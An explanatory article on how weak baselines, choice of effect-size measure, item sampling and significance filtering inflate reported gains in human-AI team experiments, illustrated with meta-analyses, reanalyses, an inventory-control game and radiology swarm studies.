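# Weak baselines and inflated effect sizes in studies of human-AI teams

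## How a team's result depends on what it is compared with

In the research literature, a human-AI team is one or more people who carry out a task with help from an AI system, such as a radiologist who reads a scan after seeing a program's diagnosis or a programmer who works with a coding assistant. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on such teams. In most of them, people do the task with the AI, the same people or others do it without the AI, and the researchers report the difference between the two scores. That difference is the effect size, and the score they subtract is the baseline, or comparison condition.

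A baseline is weak if it is easier to beat than the alternative people would actually use instead of the team. A hospital that could let the AI read scans by itself, or have two doctors read each scan, learns little from a study showing that one doctor with AI does better than one doctor without it. An effect size is inflated if it is larger than the gain that a much larger study of the same comparison would find. Both problems can arise even when researchers collect their data correctly.

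### Augmentation and complementarity

Write H for the score of people working alone, A for the score of the AI working alone, and T for the score of the team, with higher scores better. Two differences matter:

Human augmentation = T − H

Complementarity = T − max(H, A)

Augmentation measures how much the AI helps people. Complementarity measures how far the team beats max(H, A), the higher of the human's and the AI's solo scores. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "synergy" to mean that a team outperforms both of its members.

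Complementarity can never exceed augmentation. The two are equal when people do at least as well as the AI, and they differ by A − H when the AI is better. A strong AI can therefore produce a large augmentation score even if people show no skill in using it. If people score 70% and the AI 82%, a person who copies the AI's answer on a random half of the items will score about 76%, 6 points more than people score without the AI.

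Some researchers treat complementarity as a yes-or-no property. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, set out the standard version, in which a team has complementarity if its error is smaller than both the person's and the AI's. They criticise this version because it ignores the size of the gain and the time and attention it takes, and because a poor team can satisfy it. For example, a person who scores 40% and an AI that scores 45% would qualify if they scored 50% together.

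Which of the two measures is right depends on whether anyone could use the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values. They note that in other settings, people who talk about the promise of human-AI teams usually assume that the team beats both members, since otherwise they would use the better one. Most experiments cannot show whether the team beats both members because nobody recorded the AI's own score. In an October 2026 *AutoAnalysis* synthesis of experiments with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone collected 1,955 effect sizes that compare a team with people alone, but only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone.

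### Seven comparison conditions

People alone and AI alone are the most familiar baselines, but there are others. Each represents a different alternative to forming the team.

| Comparison condition | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|
| Average unaided person | People like those in the team do the task without AI, and researchers average their scores |
| Unaided person with equal time and search tools | The same, except that people get as many minutes as the team and may look things up |
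| Pooled human judgment | Several people answer separately, and their majority vote or average is the answer |
| AI alone | The AI answers every item with nobody else involved |
| Always deferring to the AI | A person accepts whatever answer the AI puts forward |
| Fixed combination rule | A rule set in advance picks or merges the two answers, such as "take the AI's answer when its confidence is above 90%" |
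| Oracle selection | On each item the team gets credit if either the person or the AI was right |

The second condition matters because AI help often comes with other advantages. If the assisted group spends twice as long on each question, some of the gain may come from the extra time.

The AI-alone and always-defer baselines usually have the same score, since a person who copies the AI's answers gets the AI's score. The two scores differ when the AI doesn't give its own best answer. For example, if experimenters instruct an AI to argue for the wrong side on half of a set of two-option questions, a person who always defers scores 50%, even if the AI would get 90% right when asked directly.

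*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes two simple fixed rules for medical diagnosis, which are diagnosing a disease only if both the doctor and the AI find it, and diagnosing it if either does. The first rule reduces false alarms and works best when the disease is rare, while the second reduces missed cases and suits common diseases. Neither rule requires the doctor and the AI to interact, so a team that does no better than such a rule has gained nothing from interacting.

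### One invented result, reported four ways

Suppose that people alone get 70% of a set of two-option questions right, the AI alone gets 82%, and people with the AI get 80%. All of the following are true:

- The team is 10 percentage points better than people alone (80 − 70).
- The team is 14% more accurate than people alone (10 ÷ 70).
- The team makes 33% fewer errors than people alone (error falls from 30% to 20%, and 10 ÷ 30 is a third).
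- The team is 2 points worse than the AI alone (80 − 82).

The 10-point figure is an absolute gain, the difference between two scores. The next two are relative gains, which divide that difference by the baseline's accuracy or its error rate. Relative gains depend heavily on the baseline. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the relative gain in accuracy is 20% and errors fall by 20%. A rise from 89% to 99% is also 10 points, but the relative gain in accuracy is 11% and errors fall by 91%. There is a fair case for counting errors near the top of the scale, because further improvement there is usually harder for both people and machines, as Vaccaro and colleagues note. Readers still need both raw scores, because "a third fewer errors" could describe a drop in the error rate from 30% to 20% or from 3% to 2%.

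The team can also be compared with a majority vote of five people. If they answer each question separately, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the vote is right 84% of the time, more often than the team or the AI. Real people tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so the true figure would be lower, but only data on pooled judgment could show by how much. Another baseline, oracle selection, would score about 95% if the person's and the AI's errors were independent.

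Nobody can use an oracle in practice, because it requires knowing the right answers. It sets an upper limit on what a person could gain by choosing well between two answers. That limit can be high even when one of the answers is random. If the same person, who is right 70% of the time, is paired with a coin flip, the oracle score is 85%.

In practice, a team can fall far below its ceiling. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven clinical data sets in which doctors first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then gave a final decision. In one, radiologists classified knee MRI scans with support from a simulated AI. They were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with support, while the AI was right 80% of the time. The counts behind those percentages imply an oracle score of 95%. The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 507 judgments, of which the AI got 284 right and the radiologists 223.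 The final decision was right on 248 of these, slightly fewer than expected from choosing between the two answers at random. The supported radiologists therefore scored one percentage point higher than radiologists alone, the usual baseline, but three points lower than they would have by always deferring to the AI.

### Hedges' g and the spread of scores

Percentage points are no use for comparing a study of diagnostic accuracy with a study of essay quality or completion time. Meta-analysts, who combine results across studies, therefore divide each difference by the typical spread of individual scores. Hedges' g is the version that most concerns human-AI research. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula for two separate groups, with means M₁ and M₂, standard deviations SD₁ and SD₂, and n₁ and n₂ people:

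g = J × (M₁ − M₂) ÷ S

S = √[ ((n₁ − 1) × SD₁² + (n₂ − 1) × SD₂²) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

J = 1 − 3 ÷ (4 × (n₁ + n₂) − 9)

S is the pooled standard deviation, a weighted combination of the spread in the two groups. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples overestimating the standardised difference. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Lakens calls these cut-offs arbitrary and gives the example of a programme that reliably reduces suicides with an effect of only 0.1.

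The spread of scores is in the denominator of g, so g grows when the spread shrinks, even if the gain in points stays the same. With 20 people in each group, a 10-point gain gives a g of 0.49 if individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 0.98 if the standard deviation is 10 points. Researchers can halve the spread by recruiting people of similar ability. They can also shrink it by giving each person more questions, because a score averaged over many questions depends less on luck.

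Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, measured this second effect in a word-recognition data set. About a thousand people had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words, and they were some 16 milliseconds faster when a similar-looking string had flashed up first. For the same people and task, the standardised effect was 0.19 when computed from each person's average over 20 words and 0.87 when computed from their average over 420. Relative to the spread of single responses, it was 0.09.

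When the same people work with and without the AI, some researchers divide the average gain by the standard deviation of people's changes in score instead of the standard deviation of the scores themselves. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in both conditions and correlate at 0.8, a 10-point gain gives an effect size of 0.5 by the ordinary method and 0.79 by the other (before the small-sample correction). A standardised effect means little unless the reader knows which standard deviation was used and how many items each person answered.

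### People and test items

An experiment on a human-AI team tests a sample of the people who might do the job on a sample of the cases that might come up. Either sample can inflate the team's result by chance. For example, the AI may suit the eight doctors in a study better than it would suit most doctors, or it may be more accurate on the fifty scans in the test than on most scans.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out what this does to the uncertainty of a result. Suppose p people each judge all q items, once with the AI and once without. Rewritten in terms of the gain from AI help, their formula for the variance of the measured average gain is:

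Variance = V(people) ÷ p + V(items) ÷ q + 2 × V(noise) ÷ (p × q)

V(people) describes how much the true gain varies from person to person, V(items) describes how much it varies from item to item, and V(noise) describes the randomness left over in a single answer. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured gain and the true one.

Adding items reduces the second and third terms and leaves the first untouched. That is why a long test cannot make up for a short list of experts. Say that gains vary across experts with a standard deviation of 12 points and across items with one of 20 points, and that single answers carry noise of 40 points (all three figures are invented). The standard error of the average gain is then:

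| Experts | Items | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 5.8 points |
| 8 | 500 | 4.4 points |
| 8 | unlimited | 4.2 points |
| 40 | 50 | 3.6 points |

Forty experts judging 50 items give a more precise estimate than eight experts judging any number of items, and they make half as many judgments as eight experts judging 500. Adding a thousand scans would show more precisely how much the AI helps those eight doctors, but would add almost no information about how much it helps any other doctor. Having too few items limits precision in the same way. If a thousand online workers all answer the same 15 questions, the standard error stays above 5 points because the items term alone contributes that much. Brysbaert and Stevens conclude that when a study has too few people or too few items, adding more of the other may not fix it, since the number required can be infinite.

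Asking people to judge the same item twice is often impractical because they remember it. Researchers can instead have each person judge half the items with the AI and half without, and swap the halves for other people. They can also split people into two groups, one with the AI and one without, but ordinary differences in skill between the groups then add to the uncertainty.

Researchers commonly average each person's answers into a single score and run a standard test on the scores. This treats the items as if no others could have been used. Judd and colleagues warn that it can seriously inflate the false positive rate when researchers want to generalise to new items. Summaries of the literature can also ignore variation across items. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted studies by variation across participants only, although some studies tested people on as many as 500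 images and others on as few as 15.

### Why small studies that reach significance overstate the effect

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance 5% of the time if there were no true effect. Journals and readers give more attention to significant results. Small studies tend to have large standard errors, so their estimates must be large to be significant. If the true effect is smaller than this threshold, any significant estimate will exaggerate its size.

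Suppose AI help truly adds 3 points and the study's standard error is 4, slightly smaller than the eight experts above could ever achieve. An estimate is then significant only if it is more than 7.8 points from zero (1.96 × 4), so any significant gain is at least 2.6 times the true one. The study would find a significant effect about 12% of the time, and the significant gains would average nearly 10 points, more than three times the true gain. About 3% of the significant results would wrongly show that the AI does harm.

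*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this a Type M (magnitude) error and measures it by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. A significant result with the wrong sign is a Type S error. The exaggeration shrinks as studies get larger. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, a study has the usual target of an 80% chance of reaching significance, and the expected exaggeration is only 12%. For a 3-point gain, this requires a standard error of about 1.1 points. With the invented figures above, reaching that standard error would take more than 125 experts, even with unlimited items.

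Even a sample of thousands can produce a greatly inflated estimate if the true effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents had girls 8 percentage points more often than other parents. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under one point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant estimate from that survey would overstate its size about eightfold on average and have the wrong sign in 19% of cases.

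A weakness of the calculation is that someone must supply the true effect. Gelman and Carlin insist on taking it from outside evidence, since the study's own estimate is the number in doubt, but there may be little such evidence for a new kind of AI assistance. Researchers also disagree about how to use the method. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he would not typically use these tools himself, because he prefers not to summarise results by significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this because the original paper firmly recommends the calculations. The disagreement does not affect the arithmetic. Where only significant results get noticed, small studies of modest effects will overstate them. If researchers would have published a study whatever it found, it is a safer guide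 than its size alone suggests.

### Scalable oversight

AI developers rely on people to rate answers, review code and decide whether claims are true, both to train their systems and to check them. This becomes unreliable when a system produces work that few people can check by themselves. Scalable oversight, which some researchers call amplified oversight, means using AI to help people evaluate AI systems whose work they could not judge well alone. For example, one model might criticize another model's code for a human reviewer, two models might argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, or an assistant might gather evidence for a person checking facts.

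Each of these methods puts a human-AI team in charge of the evaluation, so its advocates need to show that AI help lets reviewers catch errors they would otherwise miss. They also need to show that it does not cause too much over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. The design of the method does not guarantee either result, because both depend on how people react to help that may be fluent, persuasive and mistaken. Researchers usually test this with experiments on questions whose answers they already know.

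Advocates reasonably argue for looking mainly at augmentation in these experiments, because nobody can hand the job to the AI alone when its trustworthiness is in question. But this argument also raises the standard of proof. If assisted reviewers improve only by copying a good AI, they will repeat its mistakes, and the human check will add little protection in the cases that worry its designers. A comparison with unaided reviewers doesn't show whether people are copying the AI or using its help to reach sounder judgments of their own.

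## One meta-analysis, two comparisons, opposite signs

Vaccaro and colleagues compared one large set of human-AI teams with two baselines and got effects of opposite sign. In July 2023 they searched three academic databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers the search returned, 74 met their criteria. A paper had to report an original experiment in English, give scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and include enough detail to calculate the spread of those scores. If numbers were missing, they asked the paper's authors, and if that failed, they sometimes read values off plots. The 74 papers described 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which yielded 370 effect sizes.

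The teams did better than people alone, with a pooled effect of g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, with g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). Neither result depends on any single paper, experiment or effect size, since leaving out any one of them kept the first figure between 0.61 and 0.66 and the second between −0.28 and −0.19. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an account for managers, Malone called the second result the researchers' most surprising finding.

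### How the same scores give both answers

For one experiment in the meta-analysis, researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. They also had people classify photographs of birds, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus people | Team minus better party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
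| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

On the hotel reviews, the team scored 14 points higher than people alone but 4 points lower than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored higher than the AI, so comparing the team with people is the same as comparing it with the better of the two.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The results on the two tasks fit this explanation, though the experiments did not test it directly. If people and the AI made errors independently, oracle selection, which takes the correct answer whenever either has it, would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People with AI help scored within 5 points of that on the birds but 19 points below it on the reviews.

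The whole data set shows the same split. Where the AI was stronger, teams beat people by 0.74 and lost to the AI by 0.54. Where people were stronger, teams beat them by 0.46, which counts in both comparisons. Weighting the stronger-AI cases at about 70% and the rest at 30% gives averages of 0.66 and −0.24, close to the published 0.64 and −0.23. If the stronger-AI cases had less than 46% of the weight, the second average would be positive. This arithmetic is rough, but it suggests that the sign of the headline result depends on which tasks researchers happened to choose. It also means that as AI improves at a task, augmentation can rise and complementarity can fall with no change in how well people use the help.

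The stricter comparison also has a small bias. Vaccaro and colleagues identified the better party from the observed scores, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. If people and the AI were equally accurate and each measured score had a standard error of 3 points, the higher score would exceed the true value by 1.7 points on average. This makes teams with evenly matched members look worse by comparison than they are, but it matters little where the AI is far ahead.

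### What else changed the result

The results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. On decision tasks, where people chose between set options, teams did worse than the better party by 0.27. On creative tasks, such as producing text or an image, teams did better by 0.19, but this estimate came from only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically significant (interval −0.09 to 0.48). About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks and only 10% from creative ones.

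Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the teams, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average gain in those experiments over the better of the two alone was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so there is little evidence about whether dividing the work helps.

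Effect sizes varied a great deal around both averages. The researchers estimated that something other than sampling error accounted for 97.7% of the variation between effect sizes for complementarity and 93.8% for augmentation. The averages therefore give little guidance about any particular team.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone (augmentation), but not in the one for complementarity. Less precise studies reported larger augmentation effects, as they would if small studies with disappointing results stayed unpublished. Their explanation is that researchers and journals mostly care whether the team beats people alone, so that result determines what gets published. They did not correct for the bias, saying that many correction methods can overcorrect. The 0.64 is therefore probably too high, by an unknown amount.

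### What the referees objected to

Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* contains the referees' reports and the authors' replies. The first version reviewed 25 earlier papers and reported new studies of people writing web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. After the first round of review, the authors dropped the new studies and expanded the review to 74 papers.

The most important objection for oversight concerned rare errors. One referee accepted that algorithms can beat people on average at reading scans or predicting who will break bail conditions. But the referee argued that people stay involved because they may catch unusual and damaging mistakes, and that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system. A team could therefore be less accurate than the AI on average and still be safer.

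The authors agreed that this was important. They added the comparison with people alone, which they consider suitable for high-stakes work, and recommended measures that weight errors by severity. But they did not rescore the experiments that way, so the objection still applies. Neither 0.64 nor −0.23 measures how often people prevented a disaster, and a test with a few dozen items usually won't include an error that occurs once in a thousand cases.

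Another referee disliked the term "weak synergy", which the authors were then using for a team that outperforms people working alone. The referee wrote that if a strong AI simply improves a weaker person's performance, the same could be said of Google, Word or Photoshop. The authors renamed the measure "human augmentation". A third referee asked for each comparison to be broken down by which party was stronger, because combining the cases hid important information. The authors added this breakdown to the supplement.

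### Old systems and little chance to learn

The search ended seven months after ChatGPT's release, so most of the experiments predate current models. Complementarity also varied significantly with the year of publication and the type of AI, which is another reason not to apply the average to today's systems. Malone told MIT Sloan that giving up on collaboration would be the wrong lesson, partly because generative AI looked promising.

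A different criticism is that the experiments gave people almost no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 studies. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials with no practice, and participants were never told whether they had been right. Only 10 studies included such feedback in any condition, and none of them varied it experimentally.

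Teams with feedback did better than the better party by 0.12, and teams without it did worse by 0.17. The evidence for a difference was weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.36, which means the data are a little over twice as likely if feedback matters as if it does not. When the AI also explained its answers, the difference was larger. Teams did better by 0.30 with feedback and worse by 0.31 without it, with a Bayes factor of 21. Averaging over both groups would hide these opposite effects, which could be why explanations made no difference in the original analysis.

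Berger and colleagues call their results correlational, and studies that give feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Even the gain with both feedback and explanations is estimated from only 24 effect sizes, with an interval that includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). They still have a good case that the original average is weak evidence about experienced users. It is less clear how far this helps with oversight, because people reviewing work they cannot judge alone may rarely find out whether they were right.

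### Gains when the AI is right, losses when it is wrong

When a referee doubted that human-AI teams would often outperform both the human and the AI working alone, Vaccaro and colleagues replied with a list of papers that had found this. The first paper listed was *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal and colleagues (2021). Riedl and Weidmann later reanalysed its data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026).

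Bansal and colleagues gave 1,621 people one of three tasks: judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for beer reviews, or answering reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Of these people, 283 worked alone and 1,338 saw the AI's answer, its confidence and, in most conditions, some form of explanation. On all three tasks, the human-AI teams did better than either people or the AI alone.

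| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items (AI wrong on) | 50 (8) | 50 (8) | 20 (7) |
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Team | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Team minus better party | +3.5 points | +4.9 points | +4.3 points |
| Team minus people, where the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Team minus people, where the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

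The last two rows show where the gains came from. People with AI help did better than unaided people on the items the AI got right, and worse on every one of the 23 items it got wrong. They did better overall because the AI was right more often than not. If the AI were less accurate but people gained and lost the same amounts per item, the benefit over people alone would disappear at an AI accuracy of 63% on the book reviews, 54% on the beer reviews and 37% on the LSAT.

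Riedl and Weidmann also compared the teams with oracle selection and found that they achieved 38%, 36% and 21% of the possible gain over the better party on the three tasks. People differed a lot in how much they deferred to the AI. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, these differences were nearly as large as the differences in their judgement. Someone could therefore score well just by deferring a lot to an AI that was usually right, but the same habit would hurt them with a worse AI.

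Riedl and Weidmann then asked whether the teams would still beat both members on different items of the same kind. The original analysis treated the test items as fixed. When they treated the items as a sample, the advantage held for book reviews (3.6 points, interval 1.0 to 6.6) and beer reviews (4.8 points, 1.0 to 7.2). On the LSAT the estimate was 4.2 points, but the interval included zero (−2.1 to 9.9).

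The estimate barely moved, so the LSAT advantage may still be real, but 20 questions are too few to establish a claim about LSAT reasoning in general, however many people answer them. The true uncertainty is probably greater than calculated, because the calculation fixed the AI's accuracy at 65% and so left out the chance that it would do better or worse on other questions. The evidence for losses where the AI was wrong was stronger, with intervals that excluded zero on all three tasks.

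### Are 667 people doing more than copying?

Riedl and Weidmann contrast these results with conversations between people and chatbots. Their main data come from 667 people answering multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered three questions alone and then others with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%.

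They report "synergy" of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. Both figures measure augmentation, the gain over people alone. Complementarity with GPT-4o must be much smaller, because GPT-4o alone was 15.5 points ahead of people. Adding 24 points to people's 55.5% puts the team at about 80%, 9 points above GPT-4o alone. Another of their estimates, based on how often people would switch between right and wrong answers, implies a 20-point gain over people, which would put the team about 5 points ahead of GPT-4o.

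People working alone outscored Llama, so their whole gain from using it counts as complementarity, 16 points by the first method and 13 by the second. GPT-4o looks like the better partner when the baseline is people alone, but Llama does when the baseline is whichever of the person or the AI does better alone, because a weaker AI leaves more room for complementarity. Someone choosing a model to work with would still prefer GPT-4o, since its users scored higher.

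Riedl and Weidmann give several reasons to think people were doing more than copying. The simplest is that people's scores rose, whereas copying Llama would have lowered them. People also improved on questions the AI could not reliably solve alone, where its help raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.80. That would take someone from a 50% chance of being right to 69%, compared with 80% on questions the AI could solve. People who did well with the AI on one kind of question also tended to do well on the other.

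This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a question counted as unsolvable if the AI got it right no more than half the time when tested alone. The AI could still have given some users the correct answer. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a standalone test only approximates what the AI contributes in conversation.

Better evidence comes from people who gave an answer before consulting the AI. In 1,395 cases, either the person's first answer or the AI's answer to that question in its standalone test was right, but not both. Someone who switches to the AI's answer 40% of the time, regardless of who is right, will keep 60% of their own correct answers and adopt 40% of the AI's correct answers. These two rates add up to 100%, as they would for any rate of blind switching. The actual rates added up to 147%, so people could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. By contrast,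 the radiologists reading knee scans in the previous section chose between their own answer and the AI's no better than chance.

Teams also did better than expected on questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone. They beat a rule of always using the more accurate party by 4.6 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 8.1. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that people selected and checked answers as well as copying them, but they don't show that most of the 24-point gain came from selecting and checking. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that AI help would also lead people to switch from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama.

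### A team that beat the better party

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, reported complementarity against the stricter baseline. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game in which they ordered stock for clothing products based on real sales data. The score was profit as a fraction of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with no leftover stock. Each participant ordered for three products, each under a different arrangement.

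| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering formula, alone | 0.376 |
| A language model that sees the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| A person who sees the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| A person who sees the formula's and the model's advice | 0.534 |
| The model, with a person giving guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

The "human alone" baseline here is a person who already has software advice, so it is harder to beat than an unaided person. For each product, Baek and colleagues took the better of that person's average score and the model's, and these averaged 0.484. The team scored 0.534, about 0.05 (10%) higher. Players helped most where the model missed something about the situation. For example, the model sometimes kept counting orders that never arrived as incoming stock.

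How much authority people had also seems to matter. When the model placed the orders and people only gave occasional guidance, the result was slightly worse than the model alone, though a better way of giving guidance might remove the difference. This arrangement is closer to supervising an AI than to making each decision with its advice.

An average gain like this can occur even if no one working with the model beats both their own solo score and the model's. If weak players followed the model and strong ones ignored it, the group's average would still beat both the average person and the model. Baek and colleagues therefore also compared the team with a stricter baseline, the better of each person's solo score and the model's. By this measure, the gains on the three products were 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022, an average of about 0.02. Only the first gain was statistically significant.

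They could not observe the same person playing the same product both with and without the model. But they proved a lower limit on the share of people who benefit:

Share who benefit ≥ the largest value, over all scores t, of F(t) − G(t)

F(t) is the share of people whose better solo option scores t or less, and G(t) is the share of assisted people who score t or less. If 80% of people have no solo option above some score, and 80% of assisted people exceed it, then at least 60% must have scored higher with assistance than with their better solo option. The estimated minimum shares for the three products were 60%, 30% and 36%.

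The theorem is sound, but the estimates from this experiment are probably too high. With only about 21 people per arrangement for each product, the largest gap between two groups would average about 17 percentage points even if their true distributions were identical. The two lower estimates are therefore much less impressive than they look. The experiment also covered only three products, so it shows that complementarity can happen, but not how often it would in stock control generally.

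### What counts as a team

All the main experiments in this section paired one person with an AI, but research on "human-AI teaming" also covers groups of people who use an AI together. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers in full. Based on titles and abstracts, 74 had looked like direct evidence about human-AI teaming. The full texts led the researchers to move 36 out of that group, because those papers were theoretical, did not describe the human side clearly enough, or could support only narrower conclusions.

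They identified 27 studies of one person with an AI and 23 of several people working as peers. Fourteen of the 27 used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for their outcomes. In one paper on "human-AI collaboration", endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with AI support, which is evidence about how doctors take advice. In another, researchers observed four-person intensive care teams of doctors and nurses working with an AI, so they could also examine how the staff shared knowledge and spoke up. Pooling the two as evidence about clinical teamwork would mix studies of different things.

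Shi and colleagues chose the papers to cover a wide range of cases, so these counts do not show how common the problem is. Classifying the papers also took judgement, and one pair of coders agreed on the human arrangement in only 9 of 16 papers before the researchers settled their disagreements. But the distinction affects which baseline is fair. "People alone" means the same four people without the AI for the intensive care team, and one doctor reviewing the video without AI for the endoscopist.

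## Radiologists deciding as a group through swarm software

In 2018, researchers from Stanford University and the company Unanimous AI tested the company's "swarm" software on a group of radiologists, but did not report how well the same group would have done by voting. A larger team, with researchers from both organizations, added that comparison in 2019, making it possible to separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of asking several doctors instead of one.

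### How the software reaches an answer

Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Swarm Intelligence employed to Amplify Diagnostic Accuracy in Radiology*, describe software that lets a group choose an answer through a kind of tug-of-war. Everyone logs in from their own computer and sees the same question, such as how likely it is that a patient has pneumonia, with the possible answers arranged around a puck. Each person uses a mouse to move a small magnet that pulls the puck towards an answer, and the pull is stronger when the magnet is closer. The puck follows the combined pull, so everyone can see which way the group is leaning and can hold out or switch.

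The AI's algorithms track how each person's magnet moves, estimate how strongly that person holds their view, and adjust their influence accordingly. For example, someone who sticks with one answer may count for more than someone who keeps switching, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AI-Human "Hive Mind" Diagnoses Pneumonia*. The software does not analyze the X-ray, so all the medical judgment comes from the doctors. The algorithms combine the doctors' views in place of a vote count, which makes a swarm closer to pooled human judgment than to a doctor with an AI assistant.

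The 2019 version also turns the tug-of-war into a precise probability. Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, give the formula:

Weight of an answer = (pull towards it)² ÷ (sum of the squared pulls towards all answers)

Refined probability = sum of each answer's weight × the midpoint of its range

Suppose a group pulls one and a half times as hard towards "5–25%" as towards "0–5%", and not at all towards any other answer. Squaring the pulls gives the more popular answer extra weight, so the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. The midpoints are 15% and 2.5%, so the refined probability is about 11%.

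### Eight radiologists and 50 films

In the 2018 study, eight radiologists looked for pneumonia on 50 chest X-rays. They had a few seconds to assess each film and estimate the probability of pneumonia individually, and then took up to 90 seconds to reach an answer as a swarm. The researchers counted a probability above 50% as a diagnosis of pneumonia. Individual radiologists were right 73% of the time on average, and the swarm 82%. CheXNet, a deep-learning model that Stanford researchers had built to detect pneumonia, was right on 60% of the films.

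The abstract reports that the swarm reduced errors by 33% compared with individuals and was 22% more accurate than CheXNet. The first figure is a relative gain, since errors fell from 27% to 18%. In absolute terms it is 9 percentage points, or four or five films out of 50. The second figure is an absolute gain, 82 minus 60. Putting both comparisons on the same scales gives a different impression:

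| Swarm (82%) compared with | Gain in points | Relative gain in accuracy | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual radiologists (73%) | 9 | 12% | 33% |
| CheXNet (60%) | 22 | 37% | 55% |

The swarm's advantage over doctors was less than half as large as its advantage over the model, but someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that it was larger.

The researchers tested significance with a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random, with repeats, to see how much the result varies. With 10,000 samples, the 9-point gain was significant (p < 0.01). They do not say what they redrew, but it was almost certainly the films, because they blame "a set of 50 trials" for a non-significant result on another measure. If so, every sample contained answers from the same eight radiologists in the same session, and the test does not account for variation between radiologists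 or between sessions.

The individual scores also have a problem. Radiologists gave their own estimates in five bands, and the middle band, 40% to 60%, straddled the cut-off for a diagnosis. Rosenberg and colleagues do not explain how they scored answers in that band, though they recommend finer bands in future. The swarm, unlike the individuals, went on to choose a specific value, which gave it a way to settle borderline cases.

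The biggest gap is that nobody reported how often a simple majority vote of the eight radiologists would have been right. If their errors were independent, the vote would have been right 91% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. Shared errors would lower that figure, but pooling alone could have produced some, all or more than all of the 9-point gain, and we can't tell which from the published results.

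### The missing comparison, a year later

Patel and colleagues recruited 13 radiologists and split them into groups of seven and six. Both groups read the same 50 new X-rays from Stanford patients, first individually and then as a swarm. The researchers used follow-up scans, treatment and recovery to determine which patients had pneumonia, and found that 20 did.

This time, the researchers pooled the individual answers in two simple ways, by majority vote and by averaging the probabilities. They also added CheXMax, a version of CheXNet they had retrained on better-labelled images. Each of the two swarms got 42 films right, or 84%.

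| Baseline | Accuracy | Swarm's gain in points | Reduction in errors | Extra films right, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 76% | 8 | 33% | 4 |
| Majority vote or average | 80% | 4 | 20% | 2 |
| CheXNet | 70% | 14 | 47% | 7 |
| CheXMax | 82% | 2 | 11% | 1 |

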